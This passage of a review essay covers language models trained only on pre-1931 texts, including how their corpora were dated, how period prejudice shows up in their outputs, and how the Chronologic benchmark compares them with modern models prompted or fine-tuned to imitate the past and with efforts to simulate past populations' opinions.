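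Other historical models probably have a similar lag, especially those trained mainly on books. A model with a 1913 cutoff may contain much less information about 1912 than about 1880, because people hadn't yet written the histories and biographies of that later year.

### Polish before 1918

For *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) collected about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, in 294,369 documents. Most of the documents are issues of periodicals, and four fifths of the text comes from a single digital library. Carefully annotated Polish from the same period amounts to only about a million words, but the larger corpus is much messier. In a sample of twenty passages, Kocur couldn't reconstruct nine because the OCR had run columns together or cut off the text.

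The catalogue dates were unreliable, so Kocur looked for modern words, but some words that seem modern also appear in old texts. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the press of 1914, and agitators had used the phrase "Polish people's republic" decades before the communist state existed. Dates within the texts could also mislead, since an encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 because the OCR had misread 1289, and a newspaper of 1908 gave 1968 as the year a loan would be paid off. Kocur settled on stronger signs, such as "Hitler", "Gestapo" and copyright notices, and used spelling and dates as supporting evidence. This filtering and the removal of duplicates cut 2.47% of the text, and the number of documents containing "Hitler" fell from 331 to zero.

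Some later text remained, mainly because one source dated translations by when the original work appeared. For example, the corpus includes 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. Kocur estimates that between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus is later text from this source, and acknowledges that there may be more from other sources.

Kocur trained three models, the largest with 349 million parameters, and compared how well they predicted 14 terms from the period and 14 from after 1918. The largest model's loss was 0.89 bits per byte on the period terms and 3.95 on the later ones. This means it would give a ten-letter period word a probability of about one in 500, and a later one about one in 800 billion. Two modern Polish models predicted both kinds about equally well. Because Kocur had used some of the later terms to filter the corpus, a second test used terms that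 were not part of the filter, such as penicillin, radar and helicopter, and the gap was almost the same.

This is good evidence that the model lacks most modern vocabulary, and its free answers are consistent with that. It dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896, treating it as the collapse of a building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, treating the union as one between dynasties. The model's answers don't indicate when a subject is unfamiliar, so a researcher who asks about one may get a confident answer about a different subject.

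### Too little text, and too much help

| Model | Language | Period of texts | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | English | before 1931 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | English | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | English | five cutoffs, 1913–1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| TimeCapsule | English | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 16 billion words |
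| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese | before 1840 | 0.98 billion | 1.28 billion characters |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest) | Polish | 1800–1918 | 0.35 billion | 3.1 billion words |

The amount of text limits how large a model is worth training. A common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, Kocur's corpus of 6.7 billion tokens is enough for a model of about 335 million parameters, close to the size of Kocur's largest. Training on the same text again helps, but a second pass improved Kocur's models only about half as much as moving to the next size up. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could find well over a trillion tokens of old English text, enough for a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT, from 2022. Even in English, the language with the most digitised text, historians would then have a model several years behind current ones. Stricter dating makes the shortage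 worse, because researchers have to drop documents whose dates are doubtful.

These models also fall short for reasons other than the scarcity of old text. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of Talkie with the same design and amount of computing, but on text from the web. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, even without the questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered. The team suspects that the remaining gap comes from poor OCR and a different mix of subjects in Talkie's training text.

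A base model is also hard to interview. In Luo and colleagues' recall test, Talkie's base model added a correct detail for only 8.8% of the events before its cutoff, compared with 53.3% after tuning. For later events, the figure rose from 0.3% to 0.9%. Most of the improvement probably comes from learning to answer questions, but the test can't show whether tuning also added some of Claude's knowledge. Claude did influence Talkie's style, since the 7-billion version wrote in the numbered lists of modern websites after this training. In *Introducing talkie*, a blog post that shares its title with the team's report, Willison (2026) therefore distinguishes the base model, trained entirely on out-of-copyright text, from the chat version, which depends on modern models. Levine and colleagues hope to use historical models as the judges in future.

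Luo and colleagues tried a stricter method, in which tuning answers could contain only words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". This keeps out modern vocabulary but not every modern influence, because Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, which people then reviewed, and a modern model helped choose which answers to keep. Liu and Kocur avoided the problem by releasing only base models, which can continue a newspaper column but can't reliably answer a survey.

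### The prejudices of the period

Kocur prompted the two larger Polish models with a period phrase about "the Jewish question" in Galicia, then a province of Austria-Hungary, and both continued with antisemitic material. One produced a passage about a Jewish tavern-keeper, a stock figure of the time, who was to blame for drunkenness and unfit for public office. The other imitated a demographic study, with invented and contradictory population figures.

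That prompt invited such an answer, so Kocur also had the largest model continue neutral openings 2,577 times. It mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group in 320 of the continuations (12.4%). Kocur read 32 of these and judged three prejudiced, which suggests a rate of roughly 1% across all the continuations. With only three cases, the true rate could be several times higher or lower. Five modern language models scored an earlier version of the set, but their rates differed by a factor of 6.3, so they can't establish the true rate either.

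Kocur left the prejudice in because it was common in Polish print of the time, and removing it would make the models less useful for historical research. Grigorian and Yaghoobian call the same policy "archival honesty". Their model closely associates "progress" with "empire" and "conquest". They argue that a model trained to refuse racist or imperialist text would be useless for studying the history of racism and empire. This is a strong argument for giving such a model to researchers who know what they are using, but it doesn't justify offering it to the public as a friendly voice from the past. Kocur advises against public chat versions without a filter and a clear explanation of what the model is, and the Zurich team plans to control access to sensitive material.

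## Which speaks better for the past, a model trained on old texts or a modern one told to pretend?

Historical models are trained on little or no text from after their period, but they are small and hard to talk to. A modern model is far more capable and can be told in one sentence to write like an author of 1910. However, its writing may read like that of a present-day author imitating the period. Grigorian and Yaghoobian call this "costume drama," a term they borrow from critics of historical fiction.

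Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, compared the two approaches and a compromise, fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples, here passages from old books. The models they used are now out of date, but their evaluation method still matters because the results differed between a machine judge and human readers.

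### Fooling a machine but not people

The team had models continue passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914. GPT-4o received the date of the book and either one or twenty examples of period prose. The historical model, GPT-1914, had 774 million parameters and was trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. The training would have cost about $1,440 on rented computers.

To judge the results, they trained another language model to estimate when a text was published. Its estimates for GPT-1914's continuations were distributed almost exactly like those for the real passages, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.006 (0 would mean identical distributions). For GPT-4o the divergence was 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with twenty, so extra examples didn't help. Most of its continuations looked like texts from the twenty-first century. Given a 1913 passage on photography by cold light,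 GPT-4o wrote that the technique had "revolutionized the approach to capturing images" and then discussed wildlife and candid photography.

Fine-tuning seemed to solve the problem. After training on about 2,000 passages and their continuations, the smaller GPT-4o-mini had a divergence of only 0.002. By this measure, a modern model with a small amount of fine-tuning did as well as one trained from scratch on historical texts.

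But a program that estimates dates probably relies on fairly coarse features of style, so the team also recruited human experts. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently before the First World War. One was an encyclopedia entry on beri-beri, which many doctors then blamed on a fungus rather than a poor diet. Another described a sunrise on the moon as richly coloured, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. The team wrote a question for each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these questions and answers, and tested it only on questions left out of its training.

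At first, three experts judged, one answer at a time, whether a writer of 1914 could plausibly have written it. They accepted 48% of GPT-4o-mini's answers, 64% of GPT-4o's and 80% of the fine-tuned model's. They found the task very difficult because they had to decide, for example, how ethnocentric a writer of 1914 should sound. They also judged no genuine passages for comparison, so it was unclear whether 80% was a good score.

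The team therefore showed a new group of experts four unlabeled answers to each question and had them pick the genuine one:

| Source of the answer | Share of experts' choices |
|---|---|
| Real text from 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% |

If the fine-tuned model had been indistinguishable from the real authors, experts would have chosen each about 43% of the time. Fine-tuning helped a great deal, but the experts could still detect a difference that the machine judge could not. In up to 20% of cases, depending on the model, the unmodified models revealed that they were modern by adding a disclaimer, such as a remark that something was not yet known in 1914.

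Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tentatively concluded that a convincing simulation may require pretraining on old texts, but they based this on the failure of the alternatives. The experts never judged GPT-1914, whose writing was much less coherent than GPT-4o's. If they had, they might have rejected its answers too, as nonsense rather than as anachronisms.

Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues (2025) have more faith in machine judges. In *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts*, they fine-tuned models to imitate novelists such as Dickens and Austen, judged the results with a detector trained on the novelists' real sentences, and called this kind of evaluation a reliable alternative to human judgment. It may reliably tell Dickens from Austen, but the intruder test shows that a text can pass a stylistic check and still look wrong to a knowledgeable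 reader.

Human readers also misjudge period text. Grigorian and Yaghoobian gave two English scholars ten genuine Victorian passages and ten generated by their model, TimeCapsule. The scholars judged the genuine passages to be machine-made 45% of the time. One rejected a Dickens passage because he thought the phrase "brick-and-mortar" came from the Amazon era, and accepted a generated passage because it was boring. The other spotted every generated passage but also rejected several real ones. Two readers are too few to establish a rate, but their mistakes show why it helps to give judges a genuine text for comparison.

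### The Chronologic benchmark

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a much larger test, with 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, letters, newspapers, textbooks, trial records and novels. The team sought out less common perspectives, such as the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and books published in Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. They avoided famous authors, whose words a model might have memorised. To check for memorisation, they blanked out names in passages from 16 of the books, and four modern models restored none of them in 240 attempts.

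Of the questions, 359 ask for a missing sentence or phrase, and 273 ask for a new piece of writing, such as a line of dialogue for a character in a novel. The remaining 234 test knowledge and inference, and for some of these the right response is that the information isn't available. For example, one asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna from the perspective of a 1924 radio handbook, but nobody had such an antenna until the 1940s.

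Every question comes with a description of its context. People in 1876 disagreed with each other about as much as people do today, so asking for the "Victorian" view invites a stereotype. One question asks how central Thomas Babington Macaulay, a British politician who argued for teaching Indians in English, was to the emergence of Western education in India. The context is a history published in 1922 by Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician, nationalist and historian. In the real passage, Basu wrote that Indians had led the way, and that the Hindu College had opened long before Macaulay wrote on the subject.

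The benchmark pairs this passage with several wrong answers. One comes from an 1882 report by a colonial government commission, which credited Macaulay with deciding the matter in favour of English. It is authentic period prose, and many British officials would have agreed with it. It is wrong only as an answer from Basu, so a model can't reject it for using modern words.

### Scoring by probability

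One way to score a model is to measure how probable it finds each answer, without having it write anything. For an answer made up of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid \text{context, question, } w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

Dividing by $n$ prevents long answers from losing just because they are long. The model gets the Macaulay question right if Basu's passage scores higher than the commission's and all the other wrong answers. The comparison with wrong answers is essential because a high probability for old prose doesn't by itself show that a model represents the period well. Grigorian and Yaghoobian found that Mistral-7B, a modern model about six times the size of TimeCapsule, predicted Victorian prose better than TimeCapsule did.

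The percentages of correct answers in *Chronologic* were:

| Model | Missing text | New writing | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie-1930, tuned | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 |
| Talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, base | 12.6 | 8.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on old books | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |

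The base version of Talkie-1930 came first in every category. The most informative comparison is with its twin, which was trained on web text, because the two differ only in their training data. Training on old text roughly doubled accuracy on missing text and nearly doubled it on new writing. It also raised scores for knowledge of the period by ten points, even though the twin does better on standard modern tests.

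Still, Talkie scored highest among models that all did poorly. Each question has three to seven wrong answers, so guessing would be right 12.5% to 25% of the time when there is one true answer. Talkie's 24.9% on new writing is at the top of that range. Several modern models did worse than chance, probably because the answers are long enough that their probability depends mostly on style, and modern models assign higher probability to wrong answers that sound modern.

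Fine-tuning also closed most of the gap on missing text. Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 8.6% to 36.2% after training on 119 old books, which contain 14.6 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of Talkie's training text. A large part of Talkie's advantage on missing text must therefore be style, which a modern model can learn from relatively little text. The fine-tuned Qwen reached only 14.9% on new writing, so pretraining on old text may provide something beyond style for questions that depend on a particular writer's outlook. This test leaves out the best commercial models because researchers can't easily obtain meaningful probabilities from closed models, or from models that reason at length before answering.

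### Scoring free answers

The other method lets the tested model write its own answer. For 520 fairly clear-cut questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares that answer with the real one without being told which is which, and the tested model passes if Claude judges its answer at least as good. The remaining 346 questions, including all those asking for new writing, need to be graded on a finer scale.

In the Macaulay example, a judge (Claude Sonnet 5) first compares every pair of reference answers, such as Basu's with the commission's. It picks the one that better fits an Indian nationalist of 1922, following a list of reasons for rejecting an answer. It makes each comparison twice, with the order reversed. A Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, then gives each answer a strength $\theta$ such that

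$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}.$$

The judge next compares the new answer with all the reference answers, which gives it a strength $\theta_c$. If $\bar\theta_{\text{true}}$ is the average strength of the authentic answers, the final score is

$$100 \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(a + b\,(\theta_c - \bar\theta_{\text{true}})\right)}}.$$

An answer that credits Macaulay in good 1920s prose might therefore rank below Basu's passage but above some of the modern ones, and earn partial credit.

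Underwood and colleagues estimated $b$ from answers known to fit or not to fit, but they chose $a$ so that an answer as strong as the average authentic one would score 90. Without this adjustment, such an answer would have scored between 33 and 65. Because the 90 for authentic text is a convention, the models' ranking is more informative than their distance from 90.

Anachronisms can be subtle. In one published case, GPT-4o was asked what an American army engineer would have written in 1861 about whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore guns in coastal forts. It answered that both would remain in use "until rifled technology matures further". The answer contains no obviously modern fact, but it scored only 16, probably because the phrase assumes that rifled guns would win, which an engineer in 1861 could not have known.

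The results reverse the earlier ranking. A separate model trained to date texts estimated when each text was written, and the last column shows how much later than the intended date its estimates were, on average.

| Model | Missing text | New writing | Knowledge and inference | Years too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 6.6 |
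| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on old books | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 |
| Talkie-1930, tuned | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 |
| Talkie-1930, base | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 30.2 |

The difference between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra on new writing is not statistically significant, and neither is tuned Talkie's lead over GPT-4o, because only gaps of about 11 points or more are. Each 10 points of difference between two models adds 5 percentage points, starting from 50%, to the chance that a human reader prefers the higher-scoring model's answer. A reader would therefore choose GPT-5.6 (71.7) over tuned Talkie (32.9) about 69% of the time, a clear preference but less lopsided than the scores suggest.

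Talkie does badly partly because it can't follow the instructions. The tuned version got 37.4% of the missing-text questions right when it only had to rank the options, but 6.3% when it had to write the text. The free-writing results also leave out Talkie's modern twin, so the comparison is with GPT-5.6, which differs from Talkie in size, tuning and ability to reason as well as in the age of its training text. This comparison shows which available model writes better answers, but it is weak evidence of the value of old training text.

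More surprisingly, Talkie doesn't do best on dates. Training on a century of text doesn't particularly tie a model to any one year. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen reports asking 100 copies of Talkie what year it was and getting a median answer of around 1860. One reply to another question gave Buchanan as the current president and Lincoln as his likely successor. When *Chronologic* specified a year, Talkie erred in the other direction and sounded too modern, perhaps because publishers produced more books towards the end of the period.

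### What each score is good for

A model whose probabilities matched a period's writing could be used for historical research, such as studying how manners changed. Underwood and colleagues suggest taking a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring how its probability changes with the date, country and genre in the prompt. This might show that behaviour condemned in conduct books was normal in novels. The team doesn't consider any of the models good enough for this yet.

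A high score for free writing shows only that a model can produce one suitable answer, perhaps after a long chain of reasoning. That may be enough for a chatbot that students question about the past. But the score doesn't show how common the view in that answer was, or whether the model would assign a sensible probability to a passage someone else wrote.

Free answers depend on the stated context. When the team gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong contexts, its score fell from 89.9 to 83.7 on missing text, from 93.1 to 85.9 on knowledge and from 68.0 to 54.3 on new writing. So the model does more than write in a general old-fashioned voice. But even with the wrong contexts, it scored higher on new writing than GPT-4.1 did with the right ones. A good deal of the score must come from understanding the question and writing competently in a period style, and less from speaking as a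 particular kind of person.

### From anachronism to pastiche

GPT-4o scored 26.0 on new writing, and GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 about two years later. Underwood and colleagues doubt that any company was trying to improve this skill and suggest that the improvement was a side effect of better reasoning. But most of the gain had come by GPT-5.4, which scored 68.0. Neither GPT-5.6 nor GPT-6 Astra is significantly better, so the remaining problem may not disappear on its own.

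Older models mostly fail by sounding modern. The difference can be small. To explain why blood flows, a medical textbook of 1888 has "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke", while a modern model wrote of the "primary driver". Both words existed in 1888, but the phrase was rare before 1960. It also allows for other causes, whereas the textbook's wording allows only one.

The newest models have largely overcome this, and their remaining fault is that they exaggerate whatever makes the past different from the present. When they imitate nineteenth-century novels, their characters say "thee" and "thou" where characters in the real novels wouldn't, and the women are excessively pious. Models exaggerate the differences between Democrats and Republicans in a similar way. Such exaggeration also explains how a text can seem to come from the right year and still be recognisable as pastiche.

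Fine-tuning hides the fault more than it removes it. After 340 training examples, GPT-4.1 missed the intended date by only 2.9 years. On a second measure of style, which compares a text with real period prose and with machine imitations, its score rose from 11.9 to 88.4 out of 100, while no other model exceeded 33. But its score on new writing rose by less than 11 points, and its score on missing text fell sharply. Underwood and colleagues advise against giving the second style measure much weight because it is so easy to raise. The fine-tuned model of 2025 had fooled a machine judge in much the same way.

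Breen similarly complains that chatbots playing Abraham Lincoln remain products of 2026 "underneath the top hat". When asked for a poem, GPT-5.5 wrote blank verse vaguely in the manner of T. S. Eliot, while Talkie wrote doggerel that struck Breen as closer to what newspapers and magazines actually printed. This is only one reader's impression, but typical writing of the past was often not very good, and a model trained to please readers may be too polished to imitate it.

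### How far to trust the benchmark

*Chronologic* covers one language, and about two thirds of its questions come from the 50 years after 1880. It also relies on surviving texts, whose writers were not typical of the public, so the results don't show whether a model could simulate an ordinary person from 1850.

Another limitation is the use of Claude as a judge. The results include no Anthropic models, because it would be awkward to have Claude grade itself. To check the judge, the team had six people compare 90 pairs of answers. Two readers agreed with each other 66.7% of the time, and readers agreed with the automatic scores 68.9% of the time. Claude is thus about as good as a second human reader, at least when it has a list of known faults to look for. Agreement between readers of only two thirds is a shaky standard, though the team had chosen many close pairs, on which disagreement is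 to be expected.

### Reflection or ignorance?

Based on their results, Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from making modern models reflect more on what they write, rather than from keeping later events out of the training text. The philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer held that understanding the past always combines a past point of view with a present one, because nobody can reconstruct the old view without being influenced by the present. A good historian knows how the First World War ended and can still explain what people expected in July 1914.

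Their main evidence is that models judge answers better than they write them. The team had each reasoning model choose between its own answer, which had scored below 50, and the authentic one. The models picked the authentic one 71 to 84% of the time. In a less formal trial, Claude Opus 5 examined four sentences about sleeves, two of them from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s. It correctly identified one as machine-written because the sentence named no fabric or type of sleeve, details a real fashion writer would have included for readers who wanted to order the dress. If a model can detect such faults, it could perhaps correct them before answering.

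This may be harder than it sounds. The models still chose their own weak answers in 16 to 29% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were also given the authentic passage, which a model writing a new answer does not have.

Experiments give mixed support for telling a modern model to pretend ignorance of later events. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested models told to answer as if their knowledge ended at a certain date. Three models from 2024 succeeded about 82.5% of the time when the question was directly about a later event, but only 19.2% of the time when the event merely affected the answer. For example, a model given a cutoff of 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after the cutoff. Two models trained to reason succeeded on between 48% and 72% of these indirect questions.

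But *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* found that telling GPT-4o to think step by step cut its success rate on questions of this kind from 50.5% to 25.1%, probably because thinking about the question brought up the events it was supposed to ignore. Having it restate its cutoff in one short sentence raised the rate to 64.6%. Step-by-step instructions made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b, the newest of the three models tested. The content of a model's reasoning therefore seems to matter more than its length.

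A more serious objection is that later knowledge can affect an answer without appearing in it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, tested this with obscure products, additives and organisations. They invented a similar-looking name for each real one, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a dietary fibre. Versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 played people who had supposedly never heard of the real or invented items. When asked directly, the personas never claimed to recognise a real item, but they rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than the invented ones on a seven-point scale.

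That alone might only mean real names sound more trustworthy, and Lee and colleagues had no human ratings for comparison. But for household chemicals with a bad record, the personas rated the real ones 0.57 points lower than the invented ones. A general preference for real names can't explain both results, so facts about the items probably influenced the ratings. Similarly, a modern model playing a doctor of 1910 might deny any knowledge of later medicine and still favour the treatments that turned out to work. Reflection would catch this only if the model could detect the influence.

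The best argument for training a model on old texts is that it keeps out later knowledge. Grigorian and Yaghoobian point out that a modern model has to pretend it never learned about the aeroplane, whereas theirs has no such information. Unless later text has leaked into its training data, a historical model can't favour a treatment because of a discovery that none of its texts describe. That matters more than fluent prose to a researcher who wants to know what people could have concluded from the evidence of their time.

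Neither approach has been fully tested. Nobody has built a historical model anywhere near as capable as GPT-5.6, and *Chronologic* did not have models critique and revise their answers. Even a perfect historical model would need some contact with the present before anyone could interview it, because, as Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens point out, it would have no authentic conversations between a writer of 1914 and a twenty-first-century questioner to learn from.

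## What can a model show about the opinions of people who are dead?

A model can write convincingly like an author of 1910 without showing how many people in 1910 shared that author's views. Underwood and colleagues tested the writing by comparing models' answers with real texts. Some psychologists would like to go further, by giving historical models the same questionnaires they give living people and treating the answers as data about past populations.

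### The proposal

Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, a short opinion article, that a model trained on a period's texts could provide simulated participants. These would answer the same questions and take part in the same experiments as people today. Psychologists who study how people have changed can't survey the dead, so they rely on indirect evidence. In an interview for Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*, Varnum mentions records of marriage, divorce and crime, and the words people used in books.

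Modern models have reproduced the results of many experiments on living people, including the 70 survey experiments that Ashokkumar and colleagues collected. They also resemble Western populations more than others, probably because Westerners wrote so much of their training text. The argument is that if models pick up the psychology of the people who wrote their training text, a model trained on Roman texts should pick up some Roman psychology.

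Simulating people from the past would help researchers decide which traits belong to human nature. Psychologists who find a trait on every continent often infer that people have always had it, but all their participants are alive today. Varnum, for example, would be more confident that the difference between men and women in how many sexual partners they want is a core part of human nature if it also appeared in societies from hundreds or thousands of years ago. He calls the idea speculative and expects researchers to start with people from only 100 or 150 years ago.

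Others have taken up the proposal. The Prairie Institute's *Call for PhD* describes a project on "virtual ancestors" that would answer questionnaires on subjects such as authoritarianism and belief in free will. Göttlich and colleagues hope their historical models will help extend measures of attitudes to earlier periods.

However, the success of modern models is weaker support than it seems. Their training text includes decades of opinion polls and psychology papers, which directly describe how people answer such questions. A corpus that ends in 1850 contains neither, so a model trained on it would have to infer people's answers from novels, sermons and newspapers.

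### Claims about texts, debates and populations

Poibeau's *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) argues that historical language models represent the structure of surviving archives and do not simulate past minds or populations. The paper proposes a "validity ladder" with three levels of claims: textual, discursive and population-level. If a historical model completed a sentence about married women who take paid jobs, and 80 of 100 completions were disapproving, the paper's argument implies that this result would describe the surviving archive and would not show that 80% of people disapproved.

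A textual claim would be that, in the kind of text the model was trained on, sentences like this one usually continue with disapproval. The researcher can check this claim by searching the training texts. The claim could be wrong if the model is too small to have learned the pattern or if tuning has changed its answers.

A discursive claim would be that disapproval was the usual position in public debate at the time. The model can support this claim only if its training texts are a fair selection of that debate. If they include many household manuals but few trade union papers, the model may misrepresent the debate even though it represents its texts accurately.

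If 80 of a model's 100 completions express disapproval, a researcher can't conclude that 80% of adults disapproved, or even that most did. The number of disapproving completions depends on how often people wrote such things, not on how many people believed them, and one busy columnist may have written more on the subject than a million farm workers.

Some synthetic polls of Americans have been accurate, even though modern models also learn from texts rather than from people. But researchers know which ones were accurate only because they could compare them with real polls. They can't tell a good estimate of Victorian opinion from a bad one without surveys from the period.

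### People who left no texts

Varnum accepts that the archive is biased. For most of history nobody could write, and even in societies with writing, few people could read or write and fewer still left texts that survive. The surviving texts therefore come disproportionately from educated elites. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let $q$ be the share of the population whose views the texts record, $p_w$ the share of those people who hold some opinion, and $p_n$ the share of everyone else who hold it. The share in the whole population is

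$$p = q\,p_w + (1-q)\,p_n.$$

If the texts record the views of a tenth of the population, and 70% of that tenth hold the opinion, then the share of the whole population that held it is $p = 0.07 + 0.9\,p_n$, where $p_n$ is the unknown share among everyone else. The true figure could be anywhere from 7% to 97%. Even a perfect model of the texts would only give the researcher $p_w$, the 70% among those whose views were recorded, and more text by the same kinds of people would not narrow the range.

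Many people who did write are missing too. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) point out that much writing never reached print, that archives have not digitised much of what did, and that nobody has transcribed most of the digitised handwriting. Talkie-1930 learned from English texts that all seem to come from print, so its training data leaves out most private letters and diaries, and everything immigrants wrote in other languages. Farr is not a neutral critic, because she talked to two of Talkie's creators about gaps months before its release and felt they showed little interest. But the source list that Levine and colleagues published supports her on this point.

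The effect is visible in the model's descriptions of itself, which roughly match the people who produced printed English in the nineteenth century. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Breen reports asking 70 copies of Talkie for their profession, age and place of residence. The answers overwhelmingly described men, often living in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist, gentleman and compositor (a typesetter).

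Genre matters as well as authorship. An etiquette manual describes how its author thinks people should behave, which may be very different from how they behaved or what they privately thought. Breen believes that tuning on such books made Talkie converse more like someone in a late-Victorian parlour. He suggests tuning the same base model on the records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, which include the words of accused people and witnesses. If he is right that this would produce a totally different voice, a researcher could get different "Victorian opinions" from the same base model by choosing different tuning texts.

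It is also a mistake to assume that people who left no texts disagreed with those who did. Polay and colleagues quote an answer from Talkie about women's intellectual inferiority and describe the view as one held largely by the white elite. That is a claim about the whole population too, and the elite's texts can't show whether poorer white people thought differently.

Varnum suggests two corrections, both of which he calls imperfect. The first is to adjust a historical model's answers to make up for the missing classes, using what psychologists know about how social class affects people today. In the formula, this means guessing $p_n$ from $p_w$ by assuming that class differences in 1850 were like today's. That assumption is risky when the researcher is trying to find out how people's thinking has changed. The second correction is to compare the model's answers with broader historical evidence,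 where it exists. This is safer, but a model that agrees with the evidence on one subject may still be wrong on another.

Researchers could at least use census figures to get the right mix of simulated people. They should take those figures from the census itself, because models don't always reproduce them well. *What Do Language Models Know About the Past?* (2026), a conference paper, compared six models' estimates of the occupations of American workers with census data from 1850 to 2024. The models did well for 1850 to 1880 and from 1950 onwards, but all of them did worse for 1900 to 1940. The paper suggests that copyright has kept texts from those years out of the training data. Copyright can't be the whole explanation now, since American works from before 1931 are out of copyright. In any case, a census counts farm workers and servants but doesn't record their opinions.

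### Uses that don't require a public

Breen likes historical models but doesn't want to use them as opinion polls. He argues that they can't replace reading the sources, and that a simulated Abraham Lincoln can't reveal Lincoln's private reasons for freeing the slaves. Asking a model for private reasons like these produces historical fiction, even if the style is authentic.

Breen is more hopeful about using a model to explore what historians call the "mental furniture" of a period, meaning the assumptions, authorities and vocabulary that people thought with. For example, a historian could train a model further on the works of Athanasius Kircher, a seventeenth-century Jesuit scholar, ask it about volcanoes or magnetism, and note which authorities it cites and what it takes for granted. The findings would be claims about Kircher's writing, which the historian could check against his books.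 Breen would also ask a model trained only on texts up to 1911 how likely a world war was, or see how close it could get to general relativity. The answers might show which ideas someone who had read the texts of the time could have reached, but not how many people held them.

Breen's boldest idea comes closer to silicon sampling. Researchers would use wills, parish registers, court testimony and account books to simulate a thousand ordinary French people of the late eighteenth century, then have them debate whether to overthrow the monarchy. Breen says this would not show what happened in 1789, only a range of possible versions of France. He is right, because a probate inventory lists a dead man's tools and furniture but not his opinion of the king. The model would have to fill in that opinion from other texts, mostly written by people of a different class.

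### What polls make possible

Polling organisations have surveyed the American public since the mid-1930s, so researchers can compare simulations of people from those decades with real answers. The simplest approach is to tell a modern model what date to assume. In *Chrono-Sampling*, Tamaki and Littvay (2024) had a GPT model play respondents to past American election surveys, with prompts that restricted its knowledge to the period and described the circumstances of the time. The simulated people's views of the economy shifted with political and economic conditions much as real people's had. But the study goes back only to the Reagan era, and the model's training data may have included reports of the survey results.

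A larger test, *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. Six models estimated how people in 72 countries answered survey questions in two different years between 1985 and 2022. When opinion had changed at least moderately, both of a model's estimates were closer to the same year's real answers in 80 to 87% of cases, and each estimate was closer to its own year's answers in only 9 to 15%. For instance, Canadians' views on abortion changed markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama 3.3 gave similar estimates for both years. General ignorance of the countries probably doesn't explain this, because the study excluded the questions on which each model did worst when given no date. Daryani and colleagues found much the same with their map of values. If naming a year has so little effect on estimates for recent decades, it is unlikely to produce accurate estimates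 for the nineteenth century.

### Filling the gaps in a survey

Kim and Lee get much better results because they don't rely on the language model for information about the period. They use 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 questions in the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2021, with each answer reduced to one of two options, such as agree or disagree. Most people answered only a small part of the questions, and Kim and Lee try to fill in the missing answers.

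Their system represents each question, each respondent and each survey year as an embedding, a list of 50 numbers that places similar items near each other. The language model, Alpaca-7B, is a small one from 2023. It only turns the wording of each question into numbers, which a small additional layer reduces to 50. The numbers for respondents and years start random, and training adjusts them until they predict the known answers, so people with similar beliefs end up with similar numbers.

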